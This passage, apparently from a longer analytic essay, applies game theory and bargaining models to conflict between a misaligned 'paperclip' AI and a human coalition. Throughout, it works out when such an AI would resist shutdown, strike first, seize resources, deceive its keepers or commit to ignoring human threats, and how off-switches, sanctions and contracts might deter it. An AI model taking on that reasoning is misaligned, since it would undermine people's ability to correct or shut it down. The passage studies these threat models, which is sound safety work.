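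Saklakov argues that almost every misaligned AI, meaning one with no built-in aversion to harming or disempowering people, would have an incentive to take control. That is too strong, because his own threshold for confrontation implies that the same AI stays peaceful if it would lose enough by confronting people. He would prefer to give AI systems values that make harming people unattractive to them, but he accepts that outside controls could also remove the incentive by making confrontation damaging to the AI or unlikely to succeed. Outside controls are more useful to a coalition that can't change the AI's goal.

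### Why the coalition may strike first

The coalition might attack while it is still stronger, rather than wait for the treacherous turn. Political scientists call this a preventive war. James Fearon and Robert Powell traced such wars to a commitment problem, in which the side growing stronger can't make a binding promise not to exploit its strength later.

Baliga and Sjöström model this problem as two sides that each year either divide a resource or fight a war for all of it. Suppose the resource yields $10 billion a year, so it is worth $100 billion in total at a discount factor of 0.9, and war costs each side $10 billion. The coalition has an 80% chance of winning a war this year, but only a 40% chance next year.

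If the coalition fights now, it can expect 80% of $100 billion minus the cost of the war, or $70 billion. If the coalition waits, the AI can expect $50 billion from fighting next year, so it won't accept less. That is worth $45 billion today, so even if the AI lets the coalition have everything this year, the coalition gets at most $55 billion by waiting, which is less than it can expect from attacking now.

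A smaller shift in power might not lead to war. If the AI's chance of winning rose only from 20% to 40%, the coalition could get up to $73 billion by waiting, slightly more than by fighting. But greater patience makes war more likely. With a discount factor of 0.99 and the same costs of war, the coalition would prefer to attack even with this smaller shift.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that AI could produce unusually large and sudden shifts of this kind. More data and computing power steadily improve AI models, some abilities appear abruptly, and AI systems may increasingly improve themselves. For comparison, Goldstein cites Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, meant to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons. He also reports Fearon's argument that rational opponents may still avoid war if power shifts gradually, because they can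 keep adjusting their agreement.

In the model, neither side can influence the shift in power. A coalition that controls the chip supply, however, could slow the AI's growth, and Goldstein recommends capping improvements in AI capabilities for this reason. But a cap or an off-switch can also shift power against the AI. If the coalition announced that it would install an off-switch next year, the AI would have a reason to act before then.

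The coalition might also have less to fear from a stronger AI that was satisfied with its position. Goldstein notes that a rising power with a productive trading relationship may see less reason to demand new terms. Selling the paperclip AI plenty of wire would therefore help, as long as the wire did not also make it powerful enough to win.

### How each side's fear feeds the other's

The AI can foresee the coalition's reasoning and strike first. In Saklakov's model, an AI with a 30% chance of success complies if it expects a 1% risk of shutdown per step, because it needs a 51% chance to break even. If the coalition becomes alarmed and the risk rises to 5%, the AI needs only a 17% chance, so it attacks. The coalition can work this out too, which gives it another reason to shut the AI down quickly.

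Saklakov describes the same danger as a game in which people either trust the AI or act first, while the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI loses nothing by fighting, people can't safely trust it. If it would lose by fighting, peace is possible, but people have to know this. Otherwise, they might shut down an AI that would have cooperated.

Fear of an immediate attack can lead to war even when power is not shifting. Baliga and Sjöström model two sides that each know their own reluctance to attack but not the other's. Suppose a side that strikes first wins 80% of the time and war does each side damage worth a tenth of the prize. Each side's reluctance is equivalent to losing a further 19% to 29.5% of the prize if it attacks, with every value in that range equally likely.

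Only about one side in ten would attack an opponent it knew to be peaceful. But slightly more reluctant sides should also attack, because they might be facing one of these aggressors. That raises the share of attackers to about 19%, which frightens others into attacking and raises it to 27%. The process continues until every side attacks, even though any two opponents would both have been better off if neither had attacked.

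Visible restraint can break this spiral. In a version based on work by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, a side can show that it is peaceful by not preparing its forces. The most reluctant sides take this risk if committed aggressors are rare enough. The coalition could show similar restraint by requiring an independent ruling before anyone cuts the AI's power. This would give the AI less reason to fear a sudden attack, but it would also slow the coalition's response to a real attempt.

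### The AI's own deadlines

Waiting doesn't always help the AI, because a newer model may replace it before it is strong enough to win. If the paperclip AI in the fourteen-year example has a 20% chance of being replaced each year, compliance is worth about 36 million paperclips instead of 100 million, so its break-even chance of success falls from 20% to about 7%. It should then make its attempt after four years, when its chance of success is 17%, instead of after fourteen years, when it would be 47%.

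Replacement still makes the coalition safer overall here, even though it weakens the threat of punishment. The AI has a 59% chance of being replaced before its fourth year, and if it survives that long, its attempt to seize the steelworks will probably fail. Its chance of ever seizing them falls from 47% to about 7%.

If the AI's successor will have the same goal, the AI can wait and leave the attempt to the successor. If each successor has a different but equally dangerous goal, the coalition faces a new risk with each replacement. Announcing a fixed retirement date could also provoke an attempt shortly before it.

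### Helpers the AI cannot control

The AI may need help from a more powerful system, and it may find that system as hard to control as people find the AI. The economist Joshua Gans argued in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that this control problem could stop a paperclip AI from trying to take over. He modelled a world in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns, and the paperclip AI starts with no power of its own.

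Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining it. Once switched on, such a specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources to gain more power. The paperclip AI foresees that it would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It can still safely employ a research AI, because a research AI has no power to seize resources that the paperclip AI withholds.

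Gans argues that programming the specialist to hand over everything it acquires might not work, because the specialist could never be sure that it had finished its job. It might therefore keep gathering power in case it needed more, using steel that the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips.

The argument fails if the AI can become more powerful without creating a separate agent. Gans acknowledges this, and says he can't settle whether an AI could rewrite itself and keep its original goal. Thompson assumes the opposite, that a superintelligent AI would be strong enough to control any agents it employed. The paperclip AI might also avoid the problem by using copies that care about the same total number of paperclips.

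In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib makes a broader version of the argument and calls Gans's assumptions contestable. He points out that an AI can come into conflict even with a copy that has the same goal. If each counts only the paperclips it makes itself, a more capable copy becomes a rival for steel. Salib expects AIs with roughly human abilities to recognise such dangers before they can solve them, and so to prefer pausing their own improvement. He accepts that some AIs might lack this foresight and that others might find a way to keep improved systems loyal.

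Even a moderate risk that a helper will betray the AI can discourage an attempt. Suppose a powerful helper would give the paperclip AI a 60% chance of defeating the coalition. The AI still needs at least a 20% chance of getting the steelworks for itself, so it should hold back if it thinks the helper has less than a one-in-three chance of staying loyal. If it overestimates the helper's loyalty, it may go ahead and lose everything, but the coalition could then face a stronger opponent that wants the steelworks for some other purpose.

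## Agents that commit themselves to ignoring threats

In all the plans discussed so far, the paperclip AI takes the coalition's threat as given and works out whether to comply, hide, wait or strike. It might instead try to make threatening it pointless. The argument for doing so has four premises:

1. The coalition threatens the AI only to change what it does.
2. Punishing is expensive, so the coalition won't threaten an AI that it knows will never yield.
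3. The AI can make more paperclips if nobody threatens it.
4. A capable AI can turn itself into an agent that never yields, and can prove this to the coalition.

If all four were true, a capable AI would ignore threats because it calculates so well. Punishment would then fail to deter the agents that should follow the break-even formula most closely.

### Chicken and the advantage of binding oneself

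The argument goes back to Schelling, who wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". An opponent gains nothing by pressing a negotiator who has made himself unable to give way. Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of a book on game theory, then kept seeing it in practice during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

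The usual illustration is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight for each other, and the one who swerves loses face. The table gives one driver's payoffs.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0 | −1 |
| She goes straight | 1 | −10 |

With these numbers, she should go straight only if she is more than 90% sure that the other driver will swerve. But suppose she throws her steering wheel out of the window while he is watching. Because she can no longer swerve, he can choose only between losing 1 by swerving and losing 10 by crashing, so he swerves and she wins.

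The paperclip AI could do something similar without changing its goal, either by handing the seizure of the steelworks to a machine it can't recall or by rewriting the part of itself that weighs threats. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) considers a more drastic method, in which an AI publicly changes its utility function so that giving in to blackmail counts as a heavy loss. An AI with a fixed goal couldn't use that method and would have to commit itself some other way.

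### Refusing blackmail as a policy

Some decision theorists argue that a well-designed agent wouldn't need to commit itself in advance to ignoring threats. They criticise causal decision theory, the standard academic account, in which an agent compares its possible acts by what each would cause from now on. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, illustrate what they see as its flaw with an AI that trades stocks. A researcher has obtained the AI's code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He has also written a virus that, once released, would cost him and the AI $150 million each unless the AI paid him $100 million within a day. He will release the virus only if he is sure that the AI will pay.

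Once the virus is out, an AI that follows causal decision theory pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and so releases the virus.

| What the AI would do if blackmailed | What the researcher does | The AI's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Releases the virus | $100 million |
| Refuse | Keeps the virus to himself | Nothing |

Each row describes a policy, which is a rule that gives an act for each thing the agent might observe. An *updateless* agent picks the best policy before considering its observations and sticks to it. It refuses to pay even when it sees that the virus is out, because a policy of refusing usually keeps the virus from appearing.

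Under *functional decision theory*, an agent asks how the world would differ if its decision procedure gave a different answer (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). This includes any difference in what other people had predicted by studying the procedure.

The addition matters when the blackmailer has an old copy of the agent's code. A causal agent that sees a blackmailer coming will normally bind itself to refuse. But if the blackmailer is using an old copy, the agent reasons that nothing it does now can affect what the copy shows, so it leaves itself open to blackmail. In one version of the case, Soares and Fallenstein calculate that the causal agent would pay $49 million to avoid having this weakness repaired. A functional agent treats the copy's decision and its own as one decision, so it binds itself to refuse. The coalition may well include the AI's developer, who would have such a copy.

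Real predictors make mistakes, so the researcher may sometimes release the virus against an AI that will refuse. Refusing is still the better policy if he does so less than two-thirds of the time, since two-thirds of the $150 million damage equals the $100 million demand. Refusing is risky when the demand is small and the threatened damage is large, because even rare mistakes can then make paying better. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens $1 million of damage. Refusing is better only if he wrongly targets fewer than one refuser in a thousand. At a rate of 0.09%, refusing loses $900 on average and paying loses $1,000.

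For the steelworks, this calculation gives the same break-even formula as before. If detection and punishment always work, defying every threat is the better policy as long as the coalition would punish less than 80% of the time. But the AI now has to estimate how often a coalition would punish when it knows its threats don't influence this AI.

Many philosophers reject these theories. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar, once. He thinks refusing would be insane, even though people who refuse are seldom blackmailed, because for this person "not being blackmailed isn't on the table." *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* objects that the theory sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another. Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. He adds that an agent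 that follows causal decision theory would be equally protected from blackmail if it were proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submission.

The theory is also unfinished, because nobody has worked out a general way to reason about what would happen if a decision procedure gave a different answer from the one it actually gives. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the field. Whoever is right about rationality, the coalition needs to know whether an AI might ignore threats. An AI could do so by adopting a policy, rewriting itself or relying on a machine it can't call back.

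### When the coalition would act anyway

The weakest premise is that the coalition threatens the AI only to change its behavior. If the coalition would stop the AI to protect its own members, the AI's commitment to ignoring threats gives the coalition no reason to hold off.

The steelworks figures show the difference. The coalition loses $50 billion if it lets a seizure stand.

| Response to a seizure | Coalition's total loss | Would the coalition do it to an AI that ignores threats? |
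|---|---|---|
| Wreck the mills without recovering the steelworks | $55 billion | No, unless it has another reason |
| Retake the steelworks and wreck the mills | $20 billion | Yes |

By ignoring threats, the AI can escape the first response but not the second, and it may even bring on something worse. Suppose the coalition has built a machine that will automatically wreck the mills if the AI seizes the steelworks, even though this won't recover the steelworks. An AI that heeds threats stays out, and the coalition leaves it alone. An AI that has committed itself to ignoring threats will seize the steelworks anyway, so the coalition should disarm it beforehand if it can do so for $30 billion. The AI will then make no paperclips instead of 100 million.

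Schwarz argues that followers of functional decision theory would do badly if someone set out to punish them for following it. The coalition has a practical reason to do something close to this, since it can live beside a dangerous AI only if something restrains the AI. It could add "binding yourself to ignore our threats" to its published list of forbidden acts and disarm any AI that did so. An AI could avoid being disarmed under this rule by not binding itself, so the rule would not undermine the assurance that compliance is safe.

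An AI should therefore commit itself to ignoring threats only once disarming it would do the coalition too much harm. The case for doing so is strongest when the AI has already spread around the world, because the coalition's remaining weapons would then do enormous damage to the coalition itself.

### Extortion and self-protection

An AI that wanted to resist only extortion would need a way to recognise it, but *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* notes that blackmail is hard to define. The AI would want to refuse blackmailers but still be able to bribe some of its enemies to join it. A crude rule against paying dangerous people would prevent these bribes as well as payments to blackmailers.

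One possible test counts a threat as self-protection if those making it would carry it out even knowing that it would not change the victim's behaviour, and as extortion otherwise. But a single punishment can include both. Suppose the coalition spends $15 billion of its $20 billion sanctions budget on retaking the steelworks and $5 billion on wrecking the mills. If the coalition only retook the steelworks, the AI would still have its mills and its 100 million paperclips, and would have lost nothing by trying. Only the threat to wreck the mills deters the AI, and that part looks like extortion under the test.

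Wrecking the mills also protects the coalition if the AI could use them in another attempt. Doing so costs $5 billion, which is worthwhile if there is more than a 10% chance that the AI would otherwise take the $50 billion steelworks again. The coalition has good reason to expect another attempt from an AI that has proved it ignores threats. The coalition may also want to discourage the toothbrush AI, and it would still have that motive even if the paperclip AI ignores threats. A coalition worried about such commitments should therefore choose punishments that take away the means of trying again, because it would want to use them even against an AI that ignores threats.

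Another test for extortion compares the victim's position with what it would have been if the other side had stayed away. The coalition owns the steelworks, so it sees its threat as defending its property. The paperclip AI doesn't care about ownership. It would have had the steel if the coalition had stayed away, so by this test it might count even a lock on the gate as extortion. Both sides could sincerely resolve to resist only unfair threats and still disagree about whether every important threat was unfair.

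### What the other side has to see

An AI gains nothing by secretly binding itself to ignore threats, just as a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out her steering wheel if the other driver can't see her do it. The coalition doesn't know that the AI will ignore its threats, so it will threaten the AI as before and will then punish it.

An AI's claim that it will ignore threats isn't enough to stop the coalition from making them, because an AI that would yield has just as much reason to make that claim. The machine that wrecks the mills automatically saves the coalition $50 billion if the AI yields and adds $5 billion to its losses if the AI doesn't. The coalition should therefore keep the machine running unless it is more than about 91% sure that the AI won't yield, and an announcement alone would rarely make it that sure.

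The AI would need to show the coalition how it makes decisions and that no hidden part of it could reverse them. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, last revised in July 2026, suggests that AIs might develop interpretability tools, which reveal what happens inside a model, to make commitments verifiable. Today's tools fall well short of this. Other AIs may learn to check such a commitment before people can, so the AI might deter threats from a coalition's AI members but not from its human ones.

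The coalition could also refuse to learn what the AI has committed to. In the bargaining model, an agent can close the channel through which it learns of the other's commitments, to show that committing early won't influence it. Courts do something similar when they refuse a lighter sentence to a burglar who proves that no sentence would have stopped him. But the AI can close its own channel too, and then neither side learns of the other's commitments until it is too late.

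### Races to commit first

The coalition can bind itself too, for instance by making its punishments automatic. If the side that binds itself first gets its way, each side has a reason to hurry. Daniel Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that agents who look only at future consequences threaten anyone likely to give in, and themselves give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough to stop them. Such agents may bind themselves before they have thought carefully and without knowing that the other is doing the same, like two drivers in a game of chicken who throw out their steering wheels at the same moment.

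An agent can reasonably take this risk. In the game of Chicken above, suppose both drivers will swerve if neither throws out a wheel. A driver then does better to throw hers out if she thinks there is less than a 10% chance that the other is doing the same. Two drivers who each put the chance at 5% will both throw out their wheels and crash. DiGiovanni points out more generally, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, that a conflict can leave everyone worse off even if the risk looked worth taking beforehand.

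In Kokotajlo's main example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies. Both count a demand for more than a fair share as bullying, but they use different formulas for fairness. When they meet years later, their resolutions lock them into war.

Both formulas are reasonable, but they can easily give different answers. Suppose the paperclip AI and the coalition must divide 100 tonnes of steel and get none if they fail to agree. The AI can use all of it, but the coalition can use only 50 tonnes. The *Nash solution* maximises the product of the two sides' gains, which gives each side 50 tonnes. The *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution* gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. That fraction is two-thirds here, so the AI gets about 67 tonnes and the coalition about 33. Suppose each side, meaning to ask only for a fair share, has bound itself to accept no less than it would get under the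 formula that favours it. Their demands then add up to about 117 tonnes, so they fail to agree and neither gets any steel.

In reply to the objection that serious fights are rare among people today, Kokotajlo says that an AI could make a lifelong commitment just by altering its code. He adds that an AI might be harder to retaliate against than a person and less concerned about its reputation. He stresses that he doesn't consider disaster the default outcome.

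*A high-level model of AI bargaining* describes the problem more flexibly, using two AIs, Alice and Bob, who dispute a resource. In the first phase, they can commit themselves, open or close channels of information about each other, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. This phase ends once each knows the other's complete bargaining program. In the second phase, the programs exchange demands, along with plans for what each AI will do if they fail to agree. The AIs then either divide the resource or follow those plans, which may mean fighting.

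The programs can contain conditions. Alice might write hers to demand everything if it can prove that Bob's would eventually give in, and half otherwise. She can also commit herself in part, for example by handing later decisions to a successor trained to follow a particular decision theory, while she keeps learning about Bob. The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there are only two agents, so it leaves out bluffing, reputation and the free riding that could weaken a coalition. It doesn't assume that the two will reach an equilibrium, in which each has chosen the best reply to the other.

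Attaching conditions to a commitment can make a clash less destructive. A reader of the model suggested that each side respond to an excessive demand by destroying part of the other's share instead of starting a war. If both insist on 51% of a prize, this rule leaves each with 47%. But larger demands leave them with much less. Each gets 20% if both insist on 60%, and nothing if both insist on two-thirds.

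Alternatively, a side can accept an unfair demand just rarely enough that the other side would gain more by making a fair one. If the AI demands 67 tonnes and the coalition thinks 50 is fair, the coalition could accept slightly less than three-quarters of the time. The AI would then get a little under 50 tonnes on average and would do better to ask for 50. But if it had already bound itself to demand 67, the two sides would fail to agree about one time in four.

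A sufficiently intelligent AI might find a better approach. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* claimed in April 2025 that an AI could resist the pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had committed itself. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw and claimed only that his method could keep a small overlap in demands from escalating. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to usually avoid catastrophic conflict, but sees no strong reason to think they will agree on what is fair. He adds that updateless agents still have an incentive to limit how much their decisions depend on each other's, which is how incompatible demands arise.

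### Why such an AI would not be generous

Functional and updateless agents cooperate in some situations where causal agents don't, notably with exact copies of themselves. Some people therefore hope that a paperclip AI of this kind would leave humanity a few stars out of a general spirit of cooperation. Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that it would not, because it would cooperate only when doing so yields more paperclips, and that requires the other side's behaviour to depend on its own. The AI would take advantage of a rock with "cooperate" written on it, for example, because the rock stays the same whatever the AI does.

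People may be in the rock's position. Suppose they hold a paperclip AI in a sealed computer and would release it in exchange for half the universe. They study its code, put the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50%, and decide that an expected quarter of the universe is good enough. An AI that plans to keep everything is released just as easily as one that would keep the bargain, and it ends up with twice as much. To give the AI a reason to keep the bargain, people would have to release it only if it was going to do so. Soares thinks that anyone who could read an AI's mind that well could probably build one that wanted good things for people.

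Soares answers several objections. Survivors might threaten to punish copies of the AI later if it gives them nothing, but an AI that ignores threats would not give in, at least unless the survivors would carry out the punishment even knowing it was useless. Training might have made the AI kind, but Soares considers this a false hope, and a kind AI would not be the paperclip AI. Aliens might one day pay the AI for stored records of human minds, but then people would survive because of the aliens' kindness, not the AI's decision theory.

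A reply that is harder to answer is that a single star system is only about 10<sup>−24</sup> of what the AI could reach, so even a tiny chance of benefiting from generosity might justify giving one up. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could come to put the chance that people's decision had ever depended on its generosity even lower than 10<sup>−24</sup>. That would require extraordinary confidence, since the AI would have to be just as sure that its own reasoning contained no mistake.

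His argument applies to people who have given up their leverage or are about to give it up all at once. He accepts that people would have something to offer the AI if they truly controlled its release and it could not hack or deceive them. A coalition that still controls the AI's electricity and chips also has less need to know what the AI intends, because it can deliver wire once a year, and only if the AI has stayed out of the steelworks that year.

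## Bargains with an agent that will not change its goal

The coalition could bargain with the AI by delivering wire every year, but only if the AI has stayed out of the steelworks. This changes what the AI does without changing its goal. The two sides will bargain instead of fighting only if both prefer the terms to a fight and each has some reason to expect the other to keep them.

### The bargaining range

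Political scientists analyse such deals with the bargaining model of war, which James Fearon set out in 1995. Two sides dispute something they could divide, and each compares the share on offer with what it could expect to get by fighting. Suppose the paperclip AI and the coalition dispute the world's steel, which has a total value of 1. If they fight, the AI has a 0.7 chance of getting all the steel, but the AI loses 0.1 and the coalition loses 0.15 from the fighting itself.

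The AI can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from a fight, so it prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.6. The coalition can expect 0.3 − 0.15 = 0.15, so it prefers any settlement that gives the AI less than 0.85. Both sides would therefore rather accept a settlement that gives the AI between 0.6 and 0.85 than fight. The width of this bargaining range, 0.25, is the two sides' combined loss from fighting.

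A fixed goal doesn't change these numbers. An AI that will only ever want paperclips can still prefer 70% of the steel to a fight worth 60% of it. Some fixed goals widen the range of acceptable deals. An AI that values resources by their square root would accept 49% of the steel instead of a 70% chance of getting all of it, even if fighting used up none of its resources.

The lower end of the range is the least the AI would accept to comply rather than make an attempt, so a threat of punishment lowers it. If the coalition could raise the AI's loss from fighting from 0.1 to 0.4, the AI would settle for 0.3. Without that threat, an AI that holds a tenth of the world's steel today would need another half of the supply before it preferred peace.

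Bargaining also gives the AI a reason to arm even if it never means to fight, because raising its chance of winning by 0.1 raises both ends of the bargaining range by 0.1.

### How a bargain can fail

Some prizes can't be divided. Suppose the AI places no value on less than all the steel. The coalition will concede at most 0.85, so no division satisfies both. A lottery that gave the AI a 0.75 chance of getting all the steel could satisfy both. The AI would then expect 0.75 instead of 0.6, and the coalition 0.25 instead of 0.15. However, the loser might not respect the result.

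Disagreement about strength can also leave no deal that both sides would accept. If the AI puts its chance of winning at 0.9 and the coalition puts it at 0.5, the AI will want at least 0.8 but the coalition will concede at most 0.65. With these costs, no deal is possible once the AI's estimate of its chance is more than 0.25 above the coalition's.

Even when there are deals that both sides prefer to war, they may still fight if the coalition doesn't know how strong the AI is. Suppose the AI could be strong, with a 0.7 chance of winning a war, or weak, with a 0.3 chance. A strong AI will accept no less than a 0.6 share of what is in dispute. A weak one would settle for 0.2, but could gain by claiming to be strong. If the coalition offers 0.6, it avoids war and keeps 0.4. If it offers 0.2, it keeps 0.8 when the AI is weak, but averages 0.15 from the war that follows when the AI is strong. The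 low offer is better on average if the AI has more than about a 38% chance of being weak. A coalition that was 60% sure the AI was strong would therefore still make the low offer, which a strong AI would reject and go to war.

Even if the two sides find good terms, they may also be unable to rely on them. This usually happens because power shifts, and sometimes the deal itself causes the shift. If the AI receives 0.7 of the steel and uses it to build machines that raise its chance of winning to 0.95, it will want at least 0.85 next year. Goldstein cites Fearon's example of the Golan Heights in 1967, where the high ground would have given either side a decisive advantage, so neither could safely leave it to the other.

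### Why AI and people might fail to agree

Goldstein applies this model to AIs that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humans. He expects such AIs and people to disagree about who would win, for several reasons:

- Test scores don't translate into a chance of victory, and nobody has fought a war of this kind before.
- Much of the fighting might be digital, and many weapons that work on people, such as germs and gas, would do nothing to a computer.
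- AI systems are hard to interpret and can behave unpredictably in new situations.

Even if the outcome of a conflict were hard to predict, the two sides could still bargain if they were equally unsure and reached the same estimate of their chances. But AIs may analyse evidence differently from people. People may also be overconfident, and in the extreme case assume that an AI is a docile tool and that they are certain to win, which would leave them no reason to bargain. Bluffing makes it harder still to agree on the odds, since it works best when the other side has little evidence to check it against.

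His second worry is that the two sides couldn't commit themselves to a deal. He points to the growth of AI capabilities and to disputes in which any compromise changes the balance of power. For example, an AI that is granted even a limited right to improve itself becomes somewhat stronger, and one that agrees to people's demand for an off-switch becomes weaker.

He also fears that a war would be hard to limit once it began. In his example, two sides that both hold back get 0.4 each, and two that both fight without limits get 0.1 each. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. Human enemies have often relied on what Schelling called focal points. These are conspicuous lines, such as a shoreline or the first use of nuclear weapons, that each side expects the other to respect.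 They work best when they apply to both sides. An AI may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres may stand inside human cities.

Goldstein proposes measures against each problem. To help the two sides agree about their strength, he suggests better tests of military capability, wargames, research into how AI systems work, and building AIs that weigh evidence as people do. To supply focal points, he suggests separating military from civilian AIs and perhaps giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. He also revives the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 idea of a "price list", which would match each human city with a particular cluster of computers. Other, more political proposals include giving AIs a part in democratic institutions and building them on varied designs so that they find it hard to unite against people.

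Some of these proposals conflict. AIs that all reason like people could probably unite more easily than AIs of very different designs. A territory would give the paperclip AI something to lose, but also a place to build mills out of sight. The schedule of penalties suits a coalition better because it needs no change to the AI. The coalition could publish in advance how many mills it would wreck for each steelworks the AI took, making clear to the AI that a small offence would not bring on total war.

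### Contracts in place of a truce

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) ask how the law affects the chance of such a war. They treat people as one player and AIs as another, each choosing whether to attack or ignore the other. An attack by people includes switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI means stopping people from pursuing their own goals.

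| | People attack | People ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI ignores people | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. The AI therefore does better by attacking in either case, and people face the same choice. Both attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

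Only the order of the numbers matters, and Salib and Goldstein trace that order to property law. The company that made an AI owns it and everything it earns. If the AI's goals overlap with its owner's by 40%, the owner gains by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts will back the owner. The AI also has no spare time in which to pursue its own goal. Each side has a reason to attack with full force, since a limited attack would leave the other able to strike back.

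They reject the obvious remedy, which is to forbid AIs to attack and punish those that do, because an AI that already expects its owner to delete it has nothing more to lose. This objection is sound against punishment under present law, but weaker against a coalition that can credibly promise to leave a compliant AI alone.

A legal right not to be switched off looks like such a promise, and Salib and Goldstein show that it can work in their model. The owner may still make the AI work for the owner's ends, but the right raises the AI's payoff from obeying to 1,500 and leaves people with 3,500. The AI then does better to obey than to attack, and people do better to exploit it than to ignore it. But this result depends on the exact payoffs. If a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, people would have only 3,999 to share. They would have to give the AI at least 1,000 to keep it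 from attacking, which would leave them at most 2,999, less than the 3,000 they get by ignoring it. The AI may also doubt that people will keep honouring the right, because the more generous it is, the less they get.

Their own proposal is to let AIs make contracts, own property and sue those who damage them. A contract in which both sides promised never to attack would be useless, because a successful attack would leave no court in which to sue. Courts could enforce smaller, ordinary contracts, such as one in which people give the AI computing time in return for a new vaccine. Without a contract, whichever side received its goods first would gain by not delivering its own. If a court can make the cheat pay damages, both sides do better by keeping their word.

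In the model, each honest trade is worth 3 to each side, while a successful surprise attack is worth 5,000. But an attack happens only once, while trade can continue, and after 1,667 trades each side has gained more than 5,000. Continued trade is then worth more than a successful attack, provided that neither side knows in advance when the trading will end.

### How much trade it takes

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally just mean more rounds of trade, but that is true only if the agent is very patient. With a discount factor of δ, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With a factor of 0.99, it is worth only 300. The AI can discount the future by up to about 20% a year and still prefer peace if the two sides trade every day, but by less than 1% a year if they trade once a month. An AI that expected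 its developer to replace it soon would discount the future too heavily to prefer peace in either case.

They describe cooperation as dominant, meaning best whatever the other side does, but even with trade, the AI does better to attack if people are going to attack. More valuable trade does reduce how much trust peace requires. If endless trade is worth 6,000, the AI should hold back only if it thinks people are more than 50% likely to do the same. If it is worth 10,000, about 17% is enough. Both sides therefore benefit if the AI knows how valuable trade will be.

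Salib and Goldstein cite human history as evidence that trade prevents violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as with conflict. The trial is the best evidence of cause and effect, but it measured the votes of people who could not have conquered anyone by themselves. Both sides were also human in all these cases, and neither could have replaced the other with machines.

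### Trade with an AI that no court can restrain

Contracts require courts that can make an AI pay. Thompson describes a moderately strong AI that sanctions could deter if they were easy enough to impose, then three cases in which the AI is too strong for any government to punish. In those cases, the AI holds back because it would otherwise expect to get less from people later.

In the first case, people can move to the territory of a rival AI. A patient AI then takes only part of their output each year, because it would lose their future output if they left, just as a patient AI was deterred from stealing wire by the threat of losing supplies for good. People have a reason to leave only if the rival would take less, so they lose this protection if the AIs agree not to compete.

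In the second case, a single AI rules everyone and nobody can leave. A patient AI taxes people lightly enough to keep them producing, and might commit to a fixed tax rate to give them more reason to invest. Thompson thinks the same motive would lead an AI that enslaved people to give them food, healthcare and education if these made them more productive.

In the third case, the AI has only one opportunity to take anything, perhaps because many other AIs have claims on the same people, so it gains nothing by leaving them productive. People respond by making only what they need to live on. This leaves little to steal, so an AI that wants more has to pay in advance. Suppose it could order wire that would be worth 10 million paperclips on delivery, or spend the same effort elsewhere and make 8 million. It should order the wire if waiting for delivery reduces the wire's value by no more than a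 fifth. Thompson adapts this case from economist Peter Leeson's work on traders who dealt with bandits in precolonial west central Africa.

| Case | If the AI is patient enough | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| People can move to a rival AI | It takes part of their output each year | It takes everything once, and some people leave |
| One AI rules everyone | It taxes them | It takes everything, and they then produce little |
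| The AI has one chance to take | It pays in advance | It ignores them, and they live at subsistence |

Under Thompson's own payoffs, people do better in the third case than under the single ruler, whether or not the AI is patient, even though he calls the third case the bleakest. They do better because he lets them decide first how much to produce, while he treats them as helpless under the ruler. An AI strong enough to rule people could probably threaten them until they worked, which would turn the third case into the second.

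The model of the credit arrangement also leaves out a benefit of cheating. It counts what the AI can seize from people who take its payment and deliver nothing, but not the time and effort they save by not doing the work. If that saving were large enough, they would have a reason to cheat, and an AI that foresaw this wouldn't pay them.

### When people have nothing to sell

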